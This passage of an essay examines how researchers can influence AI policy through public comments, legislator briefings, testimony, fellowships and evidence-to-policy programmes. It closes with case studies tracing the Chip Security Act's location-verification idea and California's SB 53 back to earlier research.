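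Large numbers of similar letters have less influence. Balla, Beck and colleagues found in *Lost in the Flood* that the EPA responded to mass comment campaigns procedurally but not in substance. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reports that 19% of the campaigns' requests matched the final changes on all five points compared, and 54% matched on none. Having different kinds of allies may help more. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, found that agencies change rules more for coalitions that include different kinds of organisation.

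Most of this evidence concerns formal rules, for which agencies have to answer comments, so it may overstate what a researcher can expect from responding to a request for information on AI.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three government consultations on AI: an American request for comment on AI models that anyone can download, an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI and a Colombian plan for ethical AI. They examined how each government publicised its consultation, what information it gave people, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the governments made a serious effort to reach a broad public, and that officials did not appear to respond to what people told them.

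Their figures support the first conclusion better for Colombia, where academics sent 57.5% of the replies, than for Australia. The Australian government also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables. In the United States, individuals sent 74% of the comments, and anonymous contributors strongly favoured open-source AI. In its July 2024 report, the American agency advised against restricting such models for now. The comments may not have persuaded the agency, but a government can do what many commenters wanted even when it doesn't explain how it used their comments.

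### Writing a useful comment

These findings favour comments that an official can turn into a change without much further work. A researcher can proceed as follows:

1. **Answer the numbered question.** Different officials may handle different questions, so each answer should carry its number and make sense on its own. The researcher can skip questions they know nothing about.
2. **Supply data.** This means original results, or a calculation the agency hasn't made, with the method and any doubts about it. If the source is a preprint, the comment should say so and summarise what checks it has passed.
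3. **Propose wording.** The comment should identify the section of the draft and give the exact words to add or remove. For a request for information, the researcher can describe what a future rule should require.
4. **Disclose interests.** The agency should know who paid for the work and whether the rule would affect them. A study of tobacco industry responses to a Scottish consultation on e-cigarettes recommends that governments also make references mandatory and point out industry-funded research.

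Protect Democracy's *What Makes an Effective Public Comment on a Federal Regulation* (2025) notes that US agencies require no specific format. Many comments use this freedom badly:

> We welcome this important consultation and urge the agency to adopt a robust, risk-based approach that supports both innovation and safety.

An official could agree with all of it and still have nothing to do. Suppose the agency's seventh question is whether a rule on dangerous AI models should use training compute alone. A better answer, with invented figures, would be:

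> **Question 7.** No. We tested 60 models released since January 2025. Twelve showed dangerous abilities, and the proposed threshold would miss five of them. Adding a trigger based on test scores would catch four of those five but would also cover three models that we found harmless. To add this trigger, we suggest inserting "or that scores above the level in Appendix B" after "operations" in section 2(a). Our tests cover only hacking and biology, and our data and code are attached. A developer that this rule would cover provides 15% of our funding. It did not see this comment before we submitted it.

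The agency can check the numbers, and if it disagrees, it has to address the five models. Because it asked about using compute alone, it could probably add the trigger without publishing a new draft. The researchers also lose little by disclosing the funding, since an opponent who discovered it later could use it to discredit the data.

### Is it worth the time?

Answering consultations can take a lot of expert time. If each of the 2,664 long comments in the University of Washington study took 20 hours to write (an illustrative figure), together they took about 53,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. The researchers who wrote them could have spent some of that time briefing officials or producing new evidence.

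In *AI policymaking as drama* (2024), Powell and McKelvey say they face "still more consultation" after contributing to AI policy in Britain and Canada. They accept that consultations let experts take part in public debate, but find that hype and a sense that AI is inevitable come to dominate the process. For example, a consultation on how to adopt AI faster leaves little room for a researcher who thinks the government shouldn't adopt it at all.

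The more serious objection is that a consultation can make a settled decision look democratic. Mendelson (2012), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, describes the claim that inviting comments is essentially enough to make an agency's decision legitimate. *Public Comments Make a Difference*, an archived fact sheet from the US government's comments website, similarly lists democratic legitimacy among the benefits of commenting. If officials have already decided, researchers who comment may lend them that legitimacy and get nothing in return.

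Outsiders can rarely prove that officials made up their minds before considering the comments. In *Do Notice and Comment Periods' Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026), the Stanford law professor Richard Thompson Ford suspects that most members of a council had done so before they repealed its Standard 206, against the wishes of most commenters. The council is not a federal agency, though, and Ford concedes that the arguments against repeal may simply have failed to persuade it.

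Refusing to comment also has drawbacks. Businesses, the largest group in the University of Washington study with 709 comments, would probably keep commenting if universities stopped. A researcher who stays silent also leaves the agency with one less argument to answer and a court with less to consider later.

A sensible compromise is to comment only when the researcher has something the agency lacks and can still use. A phone call to the official named in the notice may reveal which parts of a draft are still open. If none are, a short comment on a formal rule may still be worthwhile, because it puts the evidence on the record and the agency has a duty to respond. The agency has no such duty with a request for information, so the researcher might do better to spend the time elsewhere. Organisations with similar views can also share the work by submitting a joint comment.

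Language models will probably make this harder. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* argues that sophisticated parties already use technology to game the comment process while shutting others out, and expects AI to make the process's problems worse. An agency that receives thousands of fluent, well-referenced comments will find it harder to spot the few that contain new data. Researchers should therefore put their own results in the first paragraph, before the references.

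Governments could also make it easier to see what comments achieve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Government Capacity* proposes that each proposed and final rule come with an agency statement explaining how public engagement affected it. A president could introduce a rigorous version of this requirement without a new law. Agencies might fill the statements with flattering examples, but a commenter whose proposal they rejected could at least check the statement against the docket.

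## Briefing officials and working inside government

In a briefing, a researcher meets a decision-maker to explain a finding or proposal and can hear at once what that person doubts or has misunderstood. A written comment goes to whichever official the agency assigns to read it, and the researcher may never learn what that official thought of it.

The fullest first-hand accounts of briefing legislators on AI come from advocates. Leticia García Martínez works for ControlAI, the campaign group behind the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes her meetings with members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) brings the count to 140 introductory briefings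 by February 2026. She was asking lawmakers to publicly support a campaign, which many researchers wouldn't do, but most of her practical advice applies to them too.

### What legislators know about AI

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she first met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

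Green-Lowe found similar gaps in Washington. Some offices didn't know about the hole in whistleblower law or what a data centre is, and in February 2025 he met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't readily interpret how a large language model works. García Martínez, who quotes his account, says British parliamentarians were also surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users.

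Both authors want more people to brief legislators, and neither tested anyone's knowledge. Most of these meetings took place before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and legislators have probably learned a good deal since. Even so, explaining a term the listener already knows is safer than leaving an unfamiliar one unexplained.

### A briefing, step by step

In the invented example, a research team's comment to an agency proposed adding a second trigger to a compute threshold. A US Senate committee is now drafting a bill with the same threshold, and the team wants to brief the committee's chair.

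Staff are probably better first contacts than the senator. Committee staff usually write the draft, and in a senator's office a legislative assistant often covers technology along with several other subjects. The team can find out who worked on the senator's earlier technology bills or phone the committee and ask. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow, and emailing people she had never met worked better than she expected. She kept writing to those who didn't reply, and nobody got angry. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask which colleague might also be interested.

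She met the parliamentarians themselves in 126 of her 140 introductory briefings. But she recommends trying new arguments on staff, who ask more questions and say frankly what they haven't understood. For a bill still in draft, the staff member may also be the better contact, because they have the document open on their computer.

Before the meeting, the team should read what the senator has said about AI. (British researchers can search Hansard, the official record of debates.) It should also ask the staffer how far along the draft is and what worries the office. If the staffer says small companies are complaining about the cost of tests, the team should bring its figures on how many harmless models a stricter rule would cover and leave out most of its slides on testing methods.

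The first two minutes might go like this:

> Your bill requires safety tests for any AI model built with more than a certain amount of computing power. We tested 60 recent models. Twelve of them could give dangerous help with hacking or biology, and your bill would miss five of those. We suggest adding a second trigger based on test results, and we've brought a sentence that would do it. It would catch four of the five, but it would also cover three models we found harmless, so some companies will object. Before I explain how we did the tests, is the threshold still open to change?

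This opening gives the finding, the request and the main drawback before explaining the method. It ends with a question because the answer could make the rest of the presentation useless. If the senator has already promised industry not to change the threshold, the team can use the remaining time to discuss something else, such as an early review of the rule.

García Martínez advises against unexplained terms such as "frontier systems". She wants parliamentarians to leave with an explanation they can repeat if constituents or colleagues ask why they support a proposal. One explanation she uses is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that models learn their abilities from data rather than having engineers write them line by line.

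She hands parliamentarians a 2023 statement about the risk that AI could cause human extinction and lets them read the names of the scientists and company executives who signed it, so they don't have to take her word for it. This gets their attention, but some object that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that independent scientists signed too, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. These are reasons to take the warning seriously, but they don't show that it is correct. A researcher with relevant data should bring it too.

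A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps much earlier. The team should request something the listener has the power to do. A committee staffer can put a sentence into a draft or suggest a question for a hearing, but can't promise the senator's vote. The team should also decide in advance what it would accept if it can't get its full request. García Martínez compares this to building a house, where a disagreement over a windowsill shouldn't lead to losing the permit. In the United States, asking for a change to a specific bill can count as lobbying, which tax law limits for charities, so the team should check its employer's rules first.

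The staffer will eventually ask something the team can't answer, such as whether the second trigger would drive AI companies abroad. The team studied models and has no expertise in where companies move, so it should say it doesn't know and name an economist who might. A confident guess is dangerous because the staffer may repeat it to the senator as a finding. But if the person giving the briefing can't answer half the questions, the team should have sent someone else. García Martínez tells parliamentarians when a question falls outside her expertise, and says how certain she is about the rest. She thinks sounding confident counts for little in parliament, where so many people are trying to persuade legislators.

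That evening, the team should email the one-page memo, the draft sentence and anything else it promised. The email should also correct any figures misstated in the meeting. The team should write down who agreed to do what. It's best to take notes discreetly during the meeting, since García Martínez once made a parliamentarian uneasy by writing too frantically.

Parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so she judges it by what they do afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague. For the invented team, a staffer who sends the sentence back with two questions is a better sign than one who says the briefing was fascinating.

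### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

Staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a campaign statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign, and by February 2026 it had over 100 supporters. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians. At a rate of one in three, 150 briefings would have produced only 50 supporters, so either ControlAI persuaded a much larger share of the lawmakers it met later or many people signed without a meeting.

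García Martínez reports that support spread more easily after the first 40 or 50 signatures, as supporters introduced colleagues and constituents wrote to their MPs. The forum essay *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes only about five to ten supporters to constituents' emails. The outreach had no comparison group, and parliamentarians who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation.

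Researchers and officials can also hold similar views without one having influenced the other. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reports that Oxford researchers told MPs in July 2026 that Britain can't rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. The next day, a House of Commons committee published a report with similar conclusions. The committee had presumably finished writing before the briefing, so the briefing almost certainly didn't influence the report, though earlier contact might have.

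### Giving oral testimony

Researchers testify to committees, usually at public hearings. In the US Congress, a witness normally submits a written statement, summarises it in about five minutes and then takes questions. British select committees often go straight to the questions. Both usually publish a transcript, and an opponent may quote a careless sentence from it years later, so a witness can't try out an argument and quietly drop it as they could in a staffer's office.

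Committee members are also speaking to other audiences, such as voters and journalists. They sometimes give short speeches phrased as questions, and sometimes they demand a yes or no. A member might ask whether the bill would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A witness who doesn't know could say that the bill would have required more tests, but that nobody can be sure the company would have acted on the results. The witness can also offer to send a fuller answer in writing.

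The choice of witnesses is also political. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* (Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert, 2023) reports interviews with 24 legislators, staff and policy experts about health policy in California. Interviewees said that committee chairs decide whether to hold informational hearings and choose the expert witnesses, and that legislators often see these witnesses as biased. One interviewee complained that Democrats cancelled such hearings whenever the other side offered witnesses with a competing view.

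An invitation to testify may mean that the chair already agrees with the researcher. The researcher can still accept, but should prepare for hostile questions and ask who else will testify. They should also keep the statement short, because a hearing can cover 25 to 30 bills, according to one of Ashtari and colleagues' interviewees.

### The Research-to-Policy Collaboration

Most academics don't know which congressional office needs them, and most offices don't know which academic to call. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that researchers based mainly at Pennsylvania State University developed, employs people to introduce them to each other. Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, describe its seven steps:

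1. Ask legislative offices about their goals and find legislators who are active on the subject.
2. Recruit researchers with relevant expertise into a network.
3. Match each office with researchers who can help it.
4. Train the researchers to work with legislators.
5. Bring the office and its researchers together for a meeting.
6. Agree on tasks and deadlines.
7. Keep responding to the office's needs, for example with research summaries or testimony.

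The Collaboration's staff begin with what the office already wants to do, and the researchers don't lobby for particular bills.

In a 230-day pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024). The most common requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem (37%) and summaries of its causes (23%). About 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding, or between three and four hours per request, not counting the time of the staff who arranged the meetings. The pilot showed that offices would ask for research if someone made it easy. But the pilot's developers acknowledge in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) that it didn't provide enough evidence that offices used research more, so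 they ran a randomised trial.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which took place in 2019 and covered child and family policy. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the Collaboration or to receive publicly available research materials, and 226 researchers either to the Collaboration or to a standard training course. They surveyed the offices and the researchers before the trial and again about six months later, and examined the bills the offices introduced in the first six months. Most of the staff who answered the survey were legislative assistants, and only two were chiefs of staff.

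| Outcome | Collaboration offices compared with control offices |
|---|---|
| Value placed on research for understanding a problem (conceptual use) | 7% higher (p = 0.04) |
| Value placed on research for making a decision (instrumental use) | No significant difference (p = 0.77) |
| Value placed on research for defending or attacking a proposal (tactical use) | No significant difference (p = 0.36) |
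| Offices that introduced a child or family bill with research language | 23.3% more |
| Offices that introduced a child or family bill without research language | 20.8% fewer |
| Offices that introduced any child or family bill | No difference |

The offices introduced 405 child and family bills, 108 of which contained research language. The phrase "23.3% more" could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. Crowley and colleagues probably left four offices out of the analysis, because their percentages work out only for 92. If the two groups were equal in size, a relative increase would mean about 33 Collaboration offices against 27 control offices, and a percentage-point increase about 35 against 25. The effect is respectable on either reading, but it amounts to a difference of between six and eleven offices.

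Research language included references to studies and statistical results, and calls for new studies. A bill could therefore count as containing research language without using any existing evidence, and drafters who cited a study might still have misread it.

The survey result also needs careful reading, because the scale for conceptual use seems to have included the statement that scientific evidence "should be used as a basis for making policy decisions", which sounds more like instrumental use. The first two rows of the table may therefore be less distinct than they look.

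Among researchers in the control group, knowledge of lobbying rules, belief that policy work improved their research, and contact with policymakers all fell during the trial. The Collaboration group improved on the first two, and its contact with policymakers neither rose nor fell significantly. The abstract says these researchers "advanced" their policy engagement, but the programme seems to have prevented a decline in contact rather than increased it.

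The people who developed the Collaboration also ran the trial, so a repeat by an independent team would be valuable. Hoelscher and colleagues adapted the programme for the Texas legislature, but their study describes its setup and doesn't test its effects. They contacted 68 offices, enrolled 21 and matched them with 45 researchers. The legislature meets for only 140 days every two years and typically receives at least 7,000 bills, which left little time for meetings and planning. Researchers probably need to introduce themselves before the session starts.

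### The trial with Brazilian mayors

Crowley and colleagues counted words in bills, while Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured whether governments changed what they did. *How Research Affects Policy* reports their two experiments, which involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first, they offered mayors and other officials the chance to pay for the results of policy evaluations. Mayors were willing to pay, and they changed their beliefs when they learned the results. They valued studies with larger samples more, but made no distinction between studies from rich and poor countries.

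The second experiment covered 1,818 municipalities and concerned letters reminding people to pay their taxes, a cheap policy that earlier research had found effective. Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about this research. More than a year later, they asked officials in the municipalities whether they were sending such letters. A mayor's attendance raised the probability that the municipality reported sending them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

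The Brazilian result is more encouraging than what DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities, where departments rarely adopted new letters. One possible reason is that the Brazilian sessions reached mayors, who could order their staff to send the letters.

Neither the Brazilian trial nor the American one involved AI. Child and family policy has decades of research behind it, and a mayor can send reminder letters without passing a law or upsetting an industry. A legislator who wants to regulate AI has to rely on newer and more disputed evidence, win a majority and face well-funded opponents. In a post that García Martínez quotes, Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. The two trials make it plausible that briefings on AI can influence legislators, but they can't show how often this happens or whether the resulting laws would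 be good.

### Relationships and "translation"

Sociotechnical research studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) conclude from two case studies that meaningful relationships are the key to getting such research into AI governance. They argue that the common advice to "translate" findings for policymakers, which usually means rewriting them in shorter and plainer language, overlooks how complicated policymaking is.

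Two cases can show how relationships helped on those occasions, but not how much they usually add to a well-written brief. The congressional trial offers some support for their value from another field, since the control offices also received research materials but had no conversation about their needs or introduction to suitable researchers. However, the Collaboration offices received the whole programme, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the relationships.

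García Martínez learned about relationships with politicians from a colleague. When an MP offered to fetch drinks before a meeting that was starting late, she said no to save time, but her colleague asked for a black americano. The colleague later explained that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to be selling something, and García Martínez now accepts the coffee.

Relying on relationships also has drawbacks. Officials may keep calling the people they already know, even when someone else knows more. One interviewee told Ashtari and colleagues that the office went to its "usual suspects" and had no way to find other relevant researchers at the University of California. Relationships also end when people change jobs, and the same study found that term limits and low pay cause high staff turnover in California's legislature. Researchers should get to know more than one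 person in an office and leave behind a memo that their successors can understand.

### Fellowships and secondments

Some researchers go to work inside government. A fellowship places someone in a legislator's office or an agency for a limited period, often a year. In a secondment, an employer temporarily lends a member of staff to the government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Newer programmes, such as TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship, place technology experts. In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes doctoral students for about three months to help write briefings for parliamentarians.

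A fellow in a congressional office may summarise research, draft questions for a hearing, meet lobbyists and comment on bills. Much of the fellow's value comes from being nearby when a question arises. If a senator plans to say in a speech that an AI model can work alone for 270 hours, a fellow who has read METR's results can point out the mistake beforehand, while an outside researcher would probably learn of it from the news.

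Ashtari and colleagues heard strong support for this kind of help. One interviewee said that almost nobody on the California committee staff had a scientific background, and that science fellows knew how to find and read research papers. Another, a legislative researcher, found lobbyists "really helpful" because staff can't use research they don't understand. Lobbyists will explain the science to a legislature that has no experts of its own. Even so, California had cut back a programme that placed doctoral students in legislative offices.

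Fellows benefit too, because they see how a bill changes, which arguments staff ignore, and how little time anyone has to read. They also return to research knowing whom to contact in government.

The main concern about fellowships is that outside organisations often pay the fellows' salaries. Legislators get free expertise, but from someone the funder helped select. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety, financed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows might steer Congress towards distant catastrophic risks and rules that favour the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda.

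The report established who funded the fellows and where they worked, but not that any of them changed a bill to suit a funder. That would be hard to find out, because a programme that selects people worried about catastrophic risk doesn't need to instruct them to raise the subject. They will probably raise it anyway. A legislator who hires staffers with known opinions doesn't need to instruct them either, though voters can remove the legislator.

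To reduce the problem, the funder can stay out of selecting fellows, the office can publish who pays them, and fellows can stay out of decisions that directly affect the funder or a likely future employer. The rules depend on the type of placement. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, US agencies can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years at first. Federal conflict-of-interest laws generally apply to these people, even if their own employer still pays them. Agencies can't use the Act to borrow staff from private companies, so an AI developer's employee would have to enter government another way.

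### Skills, hiring and career costs

Many of the skills this work requires count for little in an academic career. They include answering a question within hours, explaining a finding without jargon, and recognising when an official has stopped listening. Hoelscher and colleagues summarise research showing that Australian civil servants valued competence, integrity and benevolence in researchers. Universities also value competence, but they measure it largely through publications. Scott and colleagues note that teaching, research and university duties take priority for academics who want tenure, a permanent post. Deans increasingly ask for evidence of "impact", though universities offer little support for it.

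García Martínez disagrees with technical researchers who say they are unsuited to speaking with lawmakers. She thinks some of her colleagues with scientific training do it very well. She compares briefing to tennis, a sport she has read about and queued in the rain to watch at Wimbledon, though she still misses half her serves.

Training can at least teach the rules. Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues (2025), in *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, surveyed 59 people before and after a course for the Texas version of the Collaboration. Participants' average rating of their own policy knowledge rose from 24.8 to 30.3 on a scale from 7 to 35. Their self-rated confidence in handling meetings rose much less, from 32.3 to 33.7 on a scale from 10 to 40. The study had no untrained comparison group, and nobody observed the participants in a real meeting. Most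 took an online version with about two hours of video, including six minutes on meeting legislators.

Competition for entry-level places can be severe. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. This ratio reflects demand for the places but doesn't measure the quality of the applicants or fellows. Online applications take little effort, and the same person may apply to several programmes. The ratio is also a poor guide to the chances of an experienced researcher whom an agency already knows. Still, it suggests that Green-Lowe's plan to bring new people into advocacy would run short of paid posts before it ran short of volunteers, if enough of the applicants have the temperament for advocacy.

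Working inside government may hurt a researcher's career later. Researchers who spend a year in a legislator's office may publish nothing that year, and a university hiring committee can't give them credit for a confidential memo. Fellows may have to move to an expensive capital for modest pay. Some government jobs restrict whom a person can lobby afterwards. Working for a politician may also make the other party trust them less, which matters if they want to return to research that both parties will read. Think tanks are more likely to value the experience, so the career risk is greatest for people who hope to go back to a university.

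A researcher can try policy work without changing jobs. The Texas project let people who didn't have time to be matched with a legislator join as "resource" members, who answered occasional requests and spoke at webinars. In the congressional pilot, researchers spent an average of just under ten hours each.

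## Following research into law: worked cases

Most briefings and comments leave few public traces. An idea that gets as far as a bill usually leaves more, such as an early proposal, a submission or two, several drafts and a final text, nearly all of them dated. The dates can rule out some claims of influence, because a report can't have inspired a bill that came before it, but they can't prove that a proposal caused a law. Three recent American ideas left enough documents to trace: tracking the location of AI chips, the principles that an expert group drew up for California's governor, and a legal scholar's plan for private regulators of AI.

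### Location verification for AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers evade the controls. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. The shell company then disappears, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has very few resources to pursue it.

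Location verification would let someone check from a distance whether a chip is where its buyer promised to keep it. In the version Grunewald explains, a "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time puts a limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

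Here d is the distance between server and chip, t is the time from signal to reply, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its secret key. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be busy.

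Think tanks worked on this before Congress did. In January 2024, RAND and the Center for a New American Security each published a report on building export controls into the chips themselves. Later that year, IAPS published a study specifically on location verification.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House. The first version, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate", but did not specify which techniques.

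The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, did name some methods. A company could use the timing method, "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". But it could also rely on periodic on-site audits or on an American company's certification that all the chips were accounted for. An amendment dated 29 August, also from the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline from 180 days to a year.

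The White House published its AI Action Plan that same July. The plan lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, and one of them, as Transformer quotes it, is to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute", which commits them to little. The bill was already two months old, so the plan can't have been its source, but the administration's endorsement of the idea probably helped the bill's supporters.

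The bill then did not advance until 26 March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, but the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists a 42–0 vote.

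By July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures on chips and China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office. In November the Democrats won Congress, and a personal scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive raised new suspicions about the company's dealings with China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes sponsors from both parties using the scandal to demand that the measures stay in the bill.

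The three measures stayed in the defence bill. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so in early December the Chip Security Act was very likely to become law. The act would require exported chips to have a location tracking *or* inventory monitoring mechanism. The alternative from July 2025 therefore seems to have survived, and a chipmaker may be able to comply without the timing method.

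An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software, which can report where the chips are.

### Testing IAPS's claim

IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), a letter to supporters, says that the Chip Security Act incorporated the institute's research on location verification and that the Stop Stealing our Chips Act incorporated its research on a whistleblower programme. It also says that the AI Action Plan reflected the institute's recommendations on location verification. The letter ends with a request for donations, so these claims are worth checking against a second source.

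The dates are consistent with the claim, since IAPS's study came a year before the Chip Security Act. The July 2025 draft and Grunewald also share one term, "landmark" servers. But Transformer published his explanation after the date of the draft, and network engineers have long used "landmark" for servers at known positions, so the two could easily have used the word independently. The bill as introduced didn't specify a technique that could be compared with anyone's research.

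Others can also claim credit for the idea. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House select committee on China attributes the bill to concerns from its own report on DeepSeek, which concluded that the Chinese developer had used restricted Nvidia chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, promotes the same bill and timing method. Foster, a physicist by training, said in May 2025 that he knew the technical tools existed. The White House received more than 10,000 comments before it wrote the Action Plan, and IAPS's was surely not the only one to mention chips.

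These accounts can all be partly true. A committee report may have supplied the motive and several think tanks the method.

The whistleblower bill is a somewhat better match because its proposal is more specific. IAPS says it proposed a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the bill would create one there. The programme would reward and protect people who report export violations, according to the official summary in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026. It then went to the House, where WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as "held at the desk", meaning no committee has taken it up. However, American financial regulators have paid whistleblowers for more than a decade, and a Senate drafter could have copied their programme without help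 from a think tank.

IAPS probably contributed to both bills, and its claim is plausible, but the public documents don't support a word as strong as "incorporating". Neither Foster's statement nor the select committee's credits the institute. A sponsor's office could settle the matter by saying whose text it worked from.

Research also explains the Chip Security Act's contents better than its progress. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill. The technical argument for controls hardly changed over the following year, but prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, the Democrats won an election and Nvidia lost support in Washington. This looks very much like one of Kingdon's policy windows, with a proposal that happened to be ready.

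### The California report and SB 53

The second case began in 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener got SB 1047 through the legislature. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it would have let the attorney general sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He asked for better evidence and objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

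In the same month he asked three senior academics to advise him on rules for generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ordering a study straight after a veto can be a way to delay a decision, which Weiss described as a tactical use of research, and here the delay lasted a year.

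The group published a draft on 18 March 2025. It lists 24 expert reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner of CSET and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The group then received more than 60 submissions of feedback and published the final version on 17 June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). The report offers eight principles and takes no position on any bill.

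The governor had demanded evidence, and one of those principles sets the broad standard for it that Bommasani favours. Bommasani and colleagues accept simulations, modelling and historical comparison as evidence, and they draw lessons from consumer products, energy and the early internet.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report, he added requirements for transparency and incident reporting and said he was following the governor's experts. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and his office also credited the report.

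| The report's principles | SB 53 | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes |
| Developers publish information about tests before release | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large ones must include their risk assessments in summary | Yes |
| More openness about training data and effects after release | No general duty | No |
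| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Yes, for a narrow group |
| Evaluation by third parties | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but needn't use any | Barely |
| Legal protection for outside evaluators | None | No |
| A system for reporting harmful events | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, for severe incidents |
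| Thresholds that suit their purpose and can change | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies earning over $500 million a year. A state department recommends updates annually | Partly |

Of the measures left out of SB 53, outside evaluation came closest to being included. An intermediate version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with access to whatever the auditor reasonably needed and the results sent to the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, describes how this requirement was removed. Earlier versions of three other California bills, on health care and on chatbots, also had audit requirements, none of which became law.

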